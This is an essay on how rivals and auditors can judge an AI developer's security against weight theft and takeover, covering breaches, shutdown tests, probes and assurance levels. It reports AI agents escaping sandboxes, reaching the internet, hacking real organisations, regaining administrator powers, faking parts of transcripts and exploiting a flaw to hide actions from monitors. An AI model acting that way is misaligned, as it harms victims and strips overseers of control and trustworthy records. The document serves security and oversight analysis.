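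The shutdown was also incomplete at first. Staff reported by July 23 that they had stopped all work using that family of models, but on July 29 they had to shut down another version they had since found.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by checking its own past tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company whose test environment Anthropic was using, had left it open, so the models did not have to defeat any containment. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled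 cases.

These incidents are weak evidence about whether anyone could take over Anthropic, because the company says the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. They are stronger evidence about detection, because the earliest dated from April and Anthropic didn't find it until late July. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Until then, an outsider counting Anthropic's known incidents would have found none. The company later paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

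OpenAI tightened its rules in August. Fortune (2026) reported that automated monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff were to pause the run if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On September 20, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring produced an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report.

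Detection time had fallen from weeks to hours since the summer, but the off switch hadn't worked. OpenAI then paused training and most other use of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its research environments, and they again escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. The company said it found no easy way for the agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

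The safeguard that matters against a model is therefore a tested ability to shut it down, not just a written procedure. A test should be unannounced and should measure how long the company takes to stop every copy. It leaves a dated record that an outsider can check, and the outsider could also ask to watch the next test. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts for *AI Security Priorities*, who ranked the study of how AI systems could attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective areas of security work. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from more of it.

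Outsiders still depend heavily on what developers choose to show them. METR's team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed. The scope excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which is the part of the incident most relevant to a competitor worried about a takeover. The public account of that part comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

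An outsider should also ask whether the system under observation can write to the logs used as evidence. METR found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a command they appeared to run was not the one they ran. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two findings may concern different records. In October, METR and Redwood reported another flaw, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

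Public disclosures usually arrive late, too. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on 59 public incidents collected by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security. The median delay between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. A competitor should also be careful about penalising companies that disclose, because a rival with no incidents to report may not have looked for them, as Anthropic did when it found its own.

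### Seizure from inside or above

Two-person approval is good protection against a lone insider. If each approver has a 2% chance of being corrupt, and the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.04%. But if one executive can order both to sign, the risk is roughly the chance that the executive is corrupt. A chief executive who secretly had a model trained to obey him personally would be taking it over, even though he used only his own passwords.

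Protecting a system against the developer's own leaders requires giving other people powers that the leaders cannot take back on their own. For example, the head of security might report to the board, and the people who set a model's goals might have no control over its monitoring. Some of these arrangements leave written records, so an outsider auditing the developer's governance could check who can dismiss the head of security and whether anyone has ever refused to give a required second approval. Hundreds of requests without a refusal would suggest that the second approval is a formality.

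A government could take control without breaking any rule, by obtaining a court order or passing a law and having the company's own engineers carry out its instructions. The logs would then show authorised people taking approved actions. Evidence of the takeover is more likely to be political, such as a new statute or officials on the board, and a secrecy order could hide much of it.

Whether a lawful seizure counts as a takeover depends on who decides which parties are authorised. A domestic regulator would go by the law and treat the seizure as a change of management. It might see a developer that could resist a lawful order as the greater danger. A foreign competitor has no reason to accept that view. It was willing to leave the AI alone under its present owner, but if a hostile government takes control, the competitor faces the harm it feared whether or not a judge approved.

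Other competitors may care less. One that sees private developers as arms of the state will already have assumed that the government could give the orders. It might even find a seizure slightly reassuring if it fears a third party more than that government, since a state can probably guard the weights better than a company.

A developer usually cannot promise to defy its own government, so an honest claim that its system is secure against takeover has to make an exception for that government. A foreign competitor then has to judge how far the government's powers go. The competitor would worry much less about a power to stop an AI than about a power to redirect one, and might welcome a power to stop it. American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A competitor reading such a law should check whether officials could only turn a system off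 or could also decide what it does when it comes back on.

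## What can be judged from outside without the rival's help?

A rival may refuse to show outsiders its logs, provenance records or shutdown tests. A competitor then has to rely on what the rival publishes, what leaks and what it can discover for itself. An insecure developer could easily fake much of this evidence, so the competitor should ask how hard each piece would have been to fake.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

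The table lists evidence roughly in order of how hard it is to fake, starting with the easiest. Even evidence that nobody could fake may be of little use if it is old or covers only a small part of the company.

| Evidence | What faking it would take | Main weakness when it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies and system cards (the documents developers release with a model, describing its tests and safeguards) | Writing them | They mostly describe intentions |
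| Hiring | Job adverts cost little, but real security staff are expensive | A large team may still have weak defences |
| Staff accounts | Employees willing to lie, and colleagues willing to stay quiet | Each person sees only part of the company and may have a grievance |
| Buildings and suppliers | Years of construction and real purchases | Outsiders can't see how staff use the equipment |
| Disclosed breaches | Developers have little reason to invent one, but can easily hide one | Few become public |
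| Intelligence collection | Fooling a spy agency without knowing where it is looking | Only states can do it, and they rarely share it |
| Court records | Deceiving a court, at the risk of prosecution | They arrive years late and cover one case |

After the Financial Times report on its security, OpenAI said that protecting its models was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema. Any company could say this, whereas specific claims are riskier to fake because employees can recognise them as false. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a rule that only approved programs may run and a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts the rule as an SL4 measure but not the limit, because Anthropic enforces the limit in the network instead of in hardware.

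A rival's hiring gives a rough idea of how much effort it puts into security. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish recalls that in 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double soon. A competitor could have followed much of that growth through job adverts and online profiles. But it would have learned only that Anthropic was spending money on security, and a team that started from almost nothing could still have been far behind.

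Buildings are harder to fake than staff numbers. Satellite photographs can show fences and guard posts, and planning records may show when construction began, but neither can reveal weak administrator passwords. Suppliers may matter more than the main site. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into the less secure companies on the project and using them to reach others. A competitor that looked only at a rival's best-guarded data centre could miss weaker security at the rival's suppliers.

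### What can a firm lawfully find out?

A competing firm can read everything a rival publishes, attend its court trials, buy commercial satellite images and use its products within their terms. It can hire the rival's former employees, but it can't lawfully use them to obtain confidential plans. In the United States, theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A firm that paid a rival's engineer to describe the rival's defences could face that charge, even if it only wanted to know how secure the rival was.

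A state can intercept messages, recruit employees and break into networks. It can also spy on the likely thieves, which may be more useful than spying on the developer. A government with a source inside a foreign intelligence service might learn that the service has a rival's weights before the rival discovers the theft.

Even so, states miss a great deal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that senior American policymakers said they were surprised by DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A company's security is probably even harder to judge from a distance than its progress, since good and bad defences can look the same until someone attacks them. The essay also suggests that Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate than American ones, partly because China's government can monitor people at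 home more freely. If so, the US government may know less about the security of Chinese developers than China's government knows about that of American ones.

### What have people taken so far?

Apart from the incidents caused by developers' own agents, four cases show roughly what an outsider can learn from public breaches. None involves a confirmed theft of secret weights.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star and based on two unnamed sources.

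OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent its board a memo after the breach saying the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, which he called political, though the company said his security concerns had not led to it. His account is valuable because he worked inside the company, but an outsider can't tell how much the dispute influenced it. The memo is better evidence than his later interviews because he wrote it before he was fired.

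The Google case is much better documented. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied confidential files to his personal cloud account for nearly a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors showed that he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and the network cards that connect them. The Justice Department's list of what he stole doesn't include model weights. While still at Google, he was setting up his own AI company in China. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he had an intern use his badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

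A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to one day short of 12 months. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

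A competitor can therefore be confident that one insider copied Google's files for months, but it should not yet count the case as a theft by the Chinese state. The US sanctions imposed in October on Ding's company and four others don't prove that it was, because a government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus, one of the sanctioned firms, denies investing in Ding's company. The competitor also can't learn much from the case about Google's security today, since Ding's last known upload was in May 2023.

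The third case involves access to a model rather than to documents. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had offered only to selected organisations. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

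The group could send the model requests and read its answers, but it did not steal the weights or take over the model. The model kept running on computers that the group didn't control, so cutting off access would have ended the group's use of it. Using a model also doesn't give anyone the power to retrain it or stop its owner from shutting it down. People familiar with the incident told Techopedia that there was no evidence it had spread beyond an external platform to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic had not said whether anyone had removed data.

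The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The incident is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic controlled its contractors' access poorly, but weak evidence about how well it protected the model's weights. RAND's security levels concern the weights, so the incident doesn't show that Anthropic fell short of even SL1, the lowest level.

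Chinese developers have had lapses too. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported that DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz told the company. Wiz didn't report finding any weights, and theft of DeepSeek's main models would have mattered little because the company publishes their weights. The lapse was more relevant to takeover, since stolen keys can let an intruder into other systems.

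In all four cases, the public first heard from someone other than the developer: unnamed people speaking to a newspaper, prosecutors, the intruders themselves, and outside researchers. A foreign intelligence service would have had strong reason to keep quiet. Publicly known breaches therefore probably overrepresent careless or boastful intruders relative to professional spies.

### What is a year of silence worth?

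As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a secure developer has a 5% chance of being breached in a given year and an insecure one has a 40% chance. A quarter of breaches at either kind of developer become public. A competitor initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be secure or insecure, then goes a year without hearing of a breach there.

A secure developer has a publicly quiet year with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.25, or 98.75%, and an insecure one with probability 1 − 0.40 × 0.25, or 90%. After a quiet year, the competitor's estimate that the rival is secure rises only from 50% to 0.9875 / (0.9875 + 0.90), or about 52%.

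It would take about three quiet years to raise the estimate to 57%, roughly the level at which the competitor in the opening example would hold off. Even that assumes the rival's defences and its attackers stay the same throughout, which is unlikely in AI.

The result depends heavily on how many breaches become public. A year with no reported breach would raise the estimate to 61% if every breach became public, but it would barely raise it, to 50.4%, if only one in twenty did. A legal duty to disclose breaches would therefore make the absence of reports more informative.

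For attacks by states, the lower figure may be closer to the truth. Ladish argues that victims never detect most of these attacks, because most of the targets named in leaked records of the US National Security Agency have never appeared in public disclosures. This evidence doesn't quite prove his claim, since a victim may notice an attack and say nothing, but outsiders don't learn of the attack in either case.

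A missing record can be very informative when the records are nearly complete. Ladish gives the example of Chinese hackers who stole 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including files on people with security clearances. The CIA kept its officers' files elsewhere, so an American diplomat who should have been in the stolen records but wasn't might well be a spy. Nobody has a comparably complete list of breaches at AI developers.

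### Why can honesty make a developer look worse?

A public breach changes the estimate far more than a quiet year does. With the original numbers, an insecure rival is eight times as likely as a secure one to have a public breach in a given year, so news of a breach would cut the competitor's estimate of the probability that the rival is secure from 50% to about 11%.

But that assumes both kinds of developer are equally likely to reveal a breach. Suppose instead that the secure one finds and announces every breach, while the insecure one announces only a tenth, because it misses some and hides others. The secure developer then has a 5% chance of a public breach each year, and the insecure one has a 4% chance. News of a breach should slightly raise the competitor's estimate that the rival is secure, to about 56%. A competitor unaware of this difference in disclosure would still cut its estimate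 to 11%, and might attack a rival because the rival had been honest about a breach.

Developers that expect criticism for disclosing a breach have a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI did not announce its 2023 intrusion and avoided public criticism for more than a year. If it had announced the breach at once, an outsider comparing it with competitors that had announced nothing might have concluded that OpenAI was the least secure, when it may only have been more open than the others.

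*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats several public lapses at Anthropic as signs of a low baseline of security. In March 2026 the company misconfigured its website software and exposed information about Mythos Preview, and it later published source code for its programming tool Claude Code by mistake. The unauthorised access to Mythos followed in April. That judgement may be right, since careless publishing and loose contractor access are basic failures. But Anthropic was attracting unusual attention at the time, and similar lapses at a less closely watched company might never have become public.

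The same essay credits Anthropic with publishing a plan that shows the gap between its current security and the security it hopes to have within about a year. It found less public detail about OpenAI's defences. Critics can quote Anthropic's plan as an admission of weakness, a risk that a company avoids by publishing nothing.

An outsider can partly correct for this by looking at how a developer handled a breach as well as whether it had one. A company that found an intruder itself within hours, said exactly what the intruder took and fixed the cause probably has better security than one that learned of a year-old breach from a journalist, even though each had one breach.

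### How good are the published estimates?

Several people have estimated where leading developers stand on RAND's scale. Thiergart gave her estimate in a talk as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force (*Security*, 2025), and the others come from sources already discussed.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most developers between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess" by someone who left Anthropic's security team in 2022 |
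| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most leading developers finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; a few perhaps starting on SL4, and some much lower | Her own estimate, which she said was "not publicly stated anywhere" |
| 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Roughly SL3 | No assessment cited |
| December 2026 | Financial Times, as reported by ProtoThema | OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3 | Security assessments described by two unnamed people |

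These four similar estimates are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they come from a small field in which people talk to one another. Ladish had discussed the subject with RAND's researchers, and later writers may have started from earlier guesses, which would make the agreement much weaker evidence.

None of these accounts explains which copies of a model the estimate covers, or whether "SL3" means RAND's goal or its checklist. Thiergart also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND's SL2 benchmarks rule out. So a company that was "just finishing SL2" could still have had a serious gap in its security.

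An average can also hide differences within one company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that developers' most dangerous models may be those they use only internally, including versions without safeguards, and that outsiders know least about these. A good rating for a company's public models would offer little reassurance if a more capable internal model were less well protected.

The Financial Times estimate seems to have the best basis, because it refers to actual security assessments. But outsiders can't check who carried them out or what they tested. Reports of the result also differ. Daily Sabah and ProtoThema put both companies at or just below level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The difference matters to a competitor that mainly fears criminals.

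Nobody in the table believes that a leading developer has fully reached SL4, and some of the people making the estimates have worked closely with these companies. A competitor can be fairly confident that a determined state could steal from most of them. It should be much less sure whether a particular company is at SL2 or SL3, and it has even less evidence about Chinese developers, because none of these sources rates them separately.

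### Why not just try to break in?

A competitor could test a rival's defences by attacking them. For a firm, that would usually still be a crime if it took nothing and only wanted reassurance. Even the Wiz researchers who found a DeepSeek database with no password went no further than listing its contents.

A state may be willing to break the rival's laws, but it can't easily make its motives clear. To learn whether the weights are safe, it has to map the rival's network, steal passwords and look for a route to the weights, which is how a thief or saboteur would also start. If the rival caught the intruder halfway, it would have good reason to assume theft or sabotage, especially if it already feared preemption.

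An AI Frontiers essay raises a similar problem with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which states would threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. Each state would have to spy on the others' progress, and the same spying could help it steal their secrets. The essay adds that failed spy missions nearly caused dangerous escalation even during the Cold War.

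The results of a probe would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a secure rival would stop a particular team of hackers 95% of the time and an insecure one would stop them 70% of the time. If a competitor initially thought there was a 50% chance that the rival was secure, a failed attack would raise that estimate to about 58%. This might be just enough to make the competitor in the opening example hold off, but only if the rival didn't notice the attack or didn't mind it.

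The competitor would also have learned only whether one team's methods worked. In 2022 a loosely organised group called Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip maker Nvidia. Ladish says the group first got in by tricking people and needed no advanced hacking tools. A highly skilled technical team that tested only Nvidia's software might have missed the weakness that Lapsus$ used. A probe by a team with only the abilities of a criminal group would reveal even less about what a state could do with a hundred specialists and a year to work.

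A successful probe is more informative because it proves that at least one attacker can get in. But it may also make the rival less secure. The intruder may leave behind passwords or tools that someone else can use, as when OpenAI's agents regained administrator powers in July with key material that earlier agents had left. The competitor would also know about a dangerous flaw but have trouble warning the rival without admitting how it found out.

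## What can an audit establish, and what can it miss?

A developer that wants rivals to trust its defences can invite testers in, which avoids most of the danger of a secret probe. It can also let them question staff, read logs and check settings that can't be seen from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that published information can't establish how secure a developer is, because many security details are rightly kept secret and take an expert to interpret.

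An *audit* here means an inspection by an independent party that sees the secret material and reports a conclusion to others. The competitor usually gets only the conclusion, so it has to work out what the auditor could have missed and whether the auditor had any reason to ignore problems.

### How auditors check a claim

A developer might claim that only 30 people can read its model weights. An auditor might start with the written policy, which limits access to 30 people. The storage system's settings are better evidence, and they might show the 30 names plus a dozen automated accounts that make backups. In an interview, an engineer might mention that her team copies the weights to a research cluster whenever it has to fix a training bug, and that 200 people use the cluster. Finally, testers could take an ordinary employee's laptop and try to reach the weights, perhaps by a route that nobody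 at the developer knew about.

The same steps work for claims about takeover. OpenAI's rules for stopping a misbehaving training run would have looked sound on paper, but an auditor who asked for a live test might have found the faulty automatic stop before it failed in September.

The auditor, not the company, should choose what to examine. Even then, sampling misses rare problems. If one machine in 1,000 holds a forgotten copy of the weights, a random check of 100 machines has only a 10% chance of including it. An automated search of every machine would do better, provided the company's list of machines is complete. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

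### Certificates, penetration tests and adversarial exercises

Many technology companies hold security certificates. *SOC 2* is a report by an accounting firm on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. The more demanding version, Type II, also covers whether staff followed the controls over a period, usually several months. *ISO 27001* is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has listed its risks, chosen controls for them and set up regular reviews.

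These certificates are fairly good evidence that a company is organised. They are almost no evidence that it could withstand a state attacker, because neither examination tests the company against attackers of any particular strength. A company could pass both with the ordinary industry practices that RAND judged inadequate against a capable state. The company also largely chooses which systems the certificate covers. A competitor would learn more from finding that a leading developer had no certificate than from finding that it had one.

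In a *penetration test*, the company hires specialists to try to break into a named system, typically for a week or two and under agreed rules, and to report the flaws they find. The rules usually forbid bribing an engineer, planting a job applicant or hacking a supplier, all of which a spy agency could realistically do. A good result shows that competent professionals found no easy way into one system by permitted methods.

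A *full adversarial exercise*, often called red-teaming, gives the testers a goal rather than a specific system to test, such as smuggling out a dummy file stored beside the real weights. They may trick employees or walk into the building. Only a few managers know about the exercise, so it also tests whether the company notices. Even a small exercise can be useful. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

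Even this falls well short of the standard state operation that RAND describes, which can involve 100 specialists for a year. A private team can't compel a telephone company to help, threaten an engineer's family, or use software flaws that an intelligence agency has collected for years.

Testers can partly compensate for having fewer capabilities than a state attacker by starting partway through the attack. The company gives them an administrator's password, as if a spy agency had already stolen it, and they see how far they can get. If they still can't extract the weights, the result is evidence about state attackers too, because it doesn't depend on how the intruder got the password. The test would not cover an attacker who had tampered with the chips before delivery.

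### How much do failed break-ins prove?

Suppose testers make 10 independent attempts to steal the dummy file, and all 10 fail. If each attempt had a probability *r* of succeeding, the probability of 10 failures would be (1 − *r*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 10 failures are compatible with attackers succeeding about one time in four.

Thirty failed attempts lower the limit to 9.5%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Ten failed attempts by one team with the same habits and tools may count as only about three independent ones, which would leave the limit at 63%.

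The limit applies only to attackers like the testers. To get the 26% figure for standard state operations, a developer would need ten exercises on that scale. By RAND's upper figures, these would require $100 million and a thousand specialists working for a year. Nobody is likely to pay for that, so claims about resisting states will have to rest partly on arguments about the design of the defences.

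However, a competitor may not need a tight limit. In the earlier example of a secret probe, one failed attack raised the competitor's estimate of the probability that the rival was secure from 50% to only about 58%. With the same numbers, ten independent failed attacks would raise it to about 95%, because an insecure rival would very rarely withstand all ten.

Those numbers hold only if the testers are good enough to tell the two kinds of rival apart. Suppose the competitor wants to know whether the rival is at SL3 or SL4, and the testers have the abilities of a criminal group. They might fail 95% of the time against an SL3 rival and 98% of the time against an SL4 one. If the competitor initially put the chance of SL4 at 50%, ten failures would raise it only to about 58%.

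A successful break-in is more informative than a failed one, but the developer will fix the flaw it exposes. After a major change, earlier failed attempts are evidence about the old system, so the count of them has to start again, at least in part.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit supports. These are separate from RAND's security levels, so a developer with SL4 defences could have only an AAL-1 audit, and an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's defences are very weak.

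Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates in the table very uncertain. The readiness dates are their judgements from January 2026, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon after.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questioning several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable at once |
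| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the model's internals; samples of logs; incident records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; basic failures of security controls | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
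| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently selected teams; unannounced inspections; records that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor relies more on direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit would catch most deception, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

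Only AAL-4 is meant to persuade an audience, such as a hostile state, that expects a well-funded developer to cheat whenever it can. It borrows from how arms control treaties are verified, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China may one day need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety and security standards. Its methods target particular ways of cheating. For example, inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering, employees would earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power, and attackers would test the verification system. The hardware would also produce signed statements about what software it is running.

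When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues considered audits at AAL-3 at least very difficult and at AAL-4 infeasible. Money is not the main obstacle, since several million dollars a year for such an audit is small compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model can cost to develop.

An audit may be worth having even if a clever cheat could pass it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of secure developers and 40% of insecure ones would pass an AAL-2 audit. After a pass, the competitor in the opening example would be about 70% confident that its rival is secure, up from 50%. Its estimate of the chance of capture would fall from 17.5% to about 12%, which is low enough for it to hold off.

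But if 90% of insecure developers could fool the auditor, a pass would leave the competitor's estimate at 51%, and it would still attack. The audit's value therefore depends mostly on why developers are insecure. Careless developers will often fail an AAL-2 audit, but those that know their weaknesses and have prepared for the auditor may pass. By Fearon's logic, the competitor should expect some developers to prepare in this way.

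Audits also become less reliable as they age. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of a company's security once or twice a year, with extra checks after serious incidents. They also want a certificate to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it fail. An annual review seems too infrequent for some questions, such as whether agents have administrator powers. At OpenAI in July, agents gained these powers, lost them and regained them within three weeks.

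### A well-defended product in front of poorly defended weights

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this error *boundary mismatch*. A developer may protect its public product well, with strong logins, limits on how many requests a customer can send, and monitoring for abuse, but leave its training systems, code and stored weights relatively exposed.

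The known cases fit this pattern. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 took information from a staff forum, and Linwei Ding copied Google's files while working there. Even an excellent audit of each company's public products would have missed these weaknesses.

The opposite error is also possible. An auditor might spend months on the main weight store and never check outside contractors' accounts, which is roughly where Anthropic's control over access to Mythos failed.

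An audit of a developer's best-known model may miss a more dangerous copy elsewhere, and settings change after the auditor leaves. A competitor reading an audit should therefore first check whether its stated scope includes every place where the weights exist. If the scope is only "the production environment", the competitor has learned little about how easily the weights could be stolen.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole. They note that information security already has professional penetration testers, and that a lead auditor could hire them or read their findings. The lead auditor would then have to make sure that the specialists covered everything between them. For example, a traditional tester might look for stolen passwords while an AI specialist looked at the model's behaviour, and neither might check who could alter the training data.

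### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses it?

An auditor that depends on the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The usual first safeguard is to make payment independent of the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. Auditors of leading AI developers could struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few of these developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

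Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

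METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This ties it to developers less than a fee would, but an evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models would still lose a great deal if developers stopped inviting it.

The companies also choose who evaluates them. A developer that expected a bad report could pick a more lenient firm, and outsiders would never know that it had considered a stricter one. Having a regulator or insurer appoint the auditor would remove this problem, and some laws already require independent audits.

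An auditor's record gives some evidence of its independence. In November 2026, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how far Anthropic's models had advanced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR has shown that it will publish unfavourable conclusions, so its favourable ones deserve more weight.

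### Could an American auditor convince China?

A competing American firm might reasonably trust a respected American auditor, but the Chinese government has much less reason to. It would expect an American auditor to obey American courts and intelligence agencies, and if it already sees private AI companies as arms of the state, it will probably see their auditors the same way. The US government would have similar doubts about a Chinese auditor's report on a Chinese developer.

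Officials in Beijing would doubt an American auditor's report that an American company is secure, even though that is the report that might prevent an attack. They would find a report of weaknesses believable, because they wouldn't expect the auditor to invent them.

The Chinese government would trust a Chinese auditor most, but an American developer could hardly let one in. The inspectors would be citizens of a country whose hackers are among the most likely to steal from the developer, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see.

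AAL-4 is meant to address this by using several independently selected teams, perhaps with members from more than one country and with security clearances. Each side could nominate a team, or both could accept one from a third country. A neutral team would still need enough access to notice deception, and each government would have to believe that the other had not recruited anyone on the team. That may be possible, since states have accepted foreign inspectors at nuclear sites, but governments would have to negotiate it because a company could not arrange it alone.

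### The auditor as a way in

Every outsider with access to a developer's systems is another person a thief could recruit, trick or hack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, sets out these risks. It draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the work and has an interest in how much access developers have to give.

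They list seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials and lingering access. The last two are easy to overlook. Someone who steals an evaluator's password can log in as the evaluator, and an account left open after the audit could let an intruder in years later.

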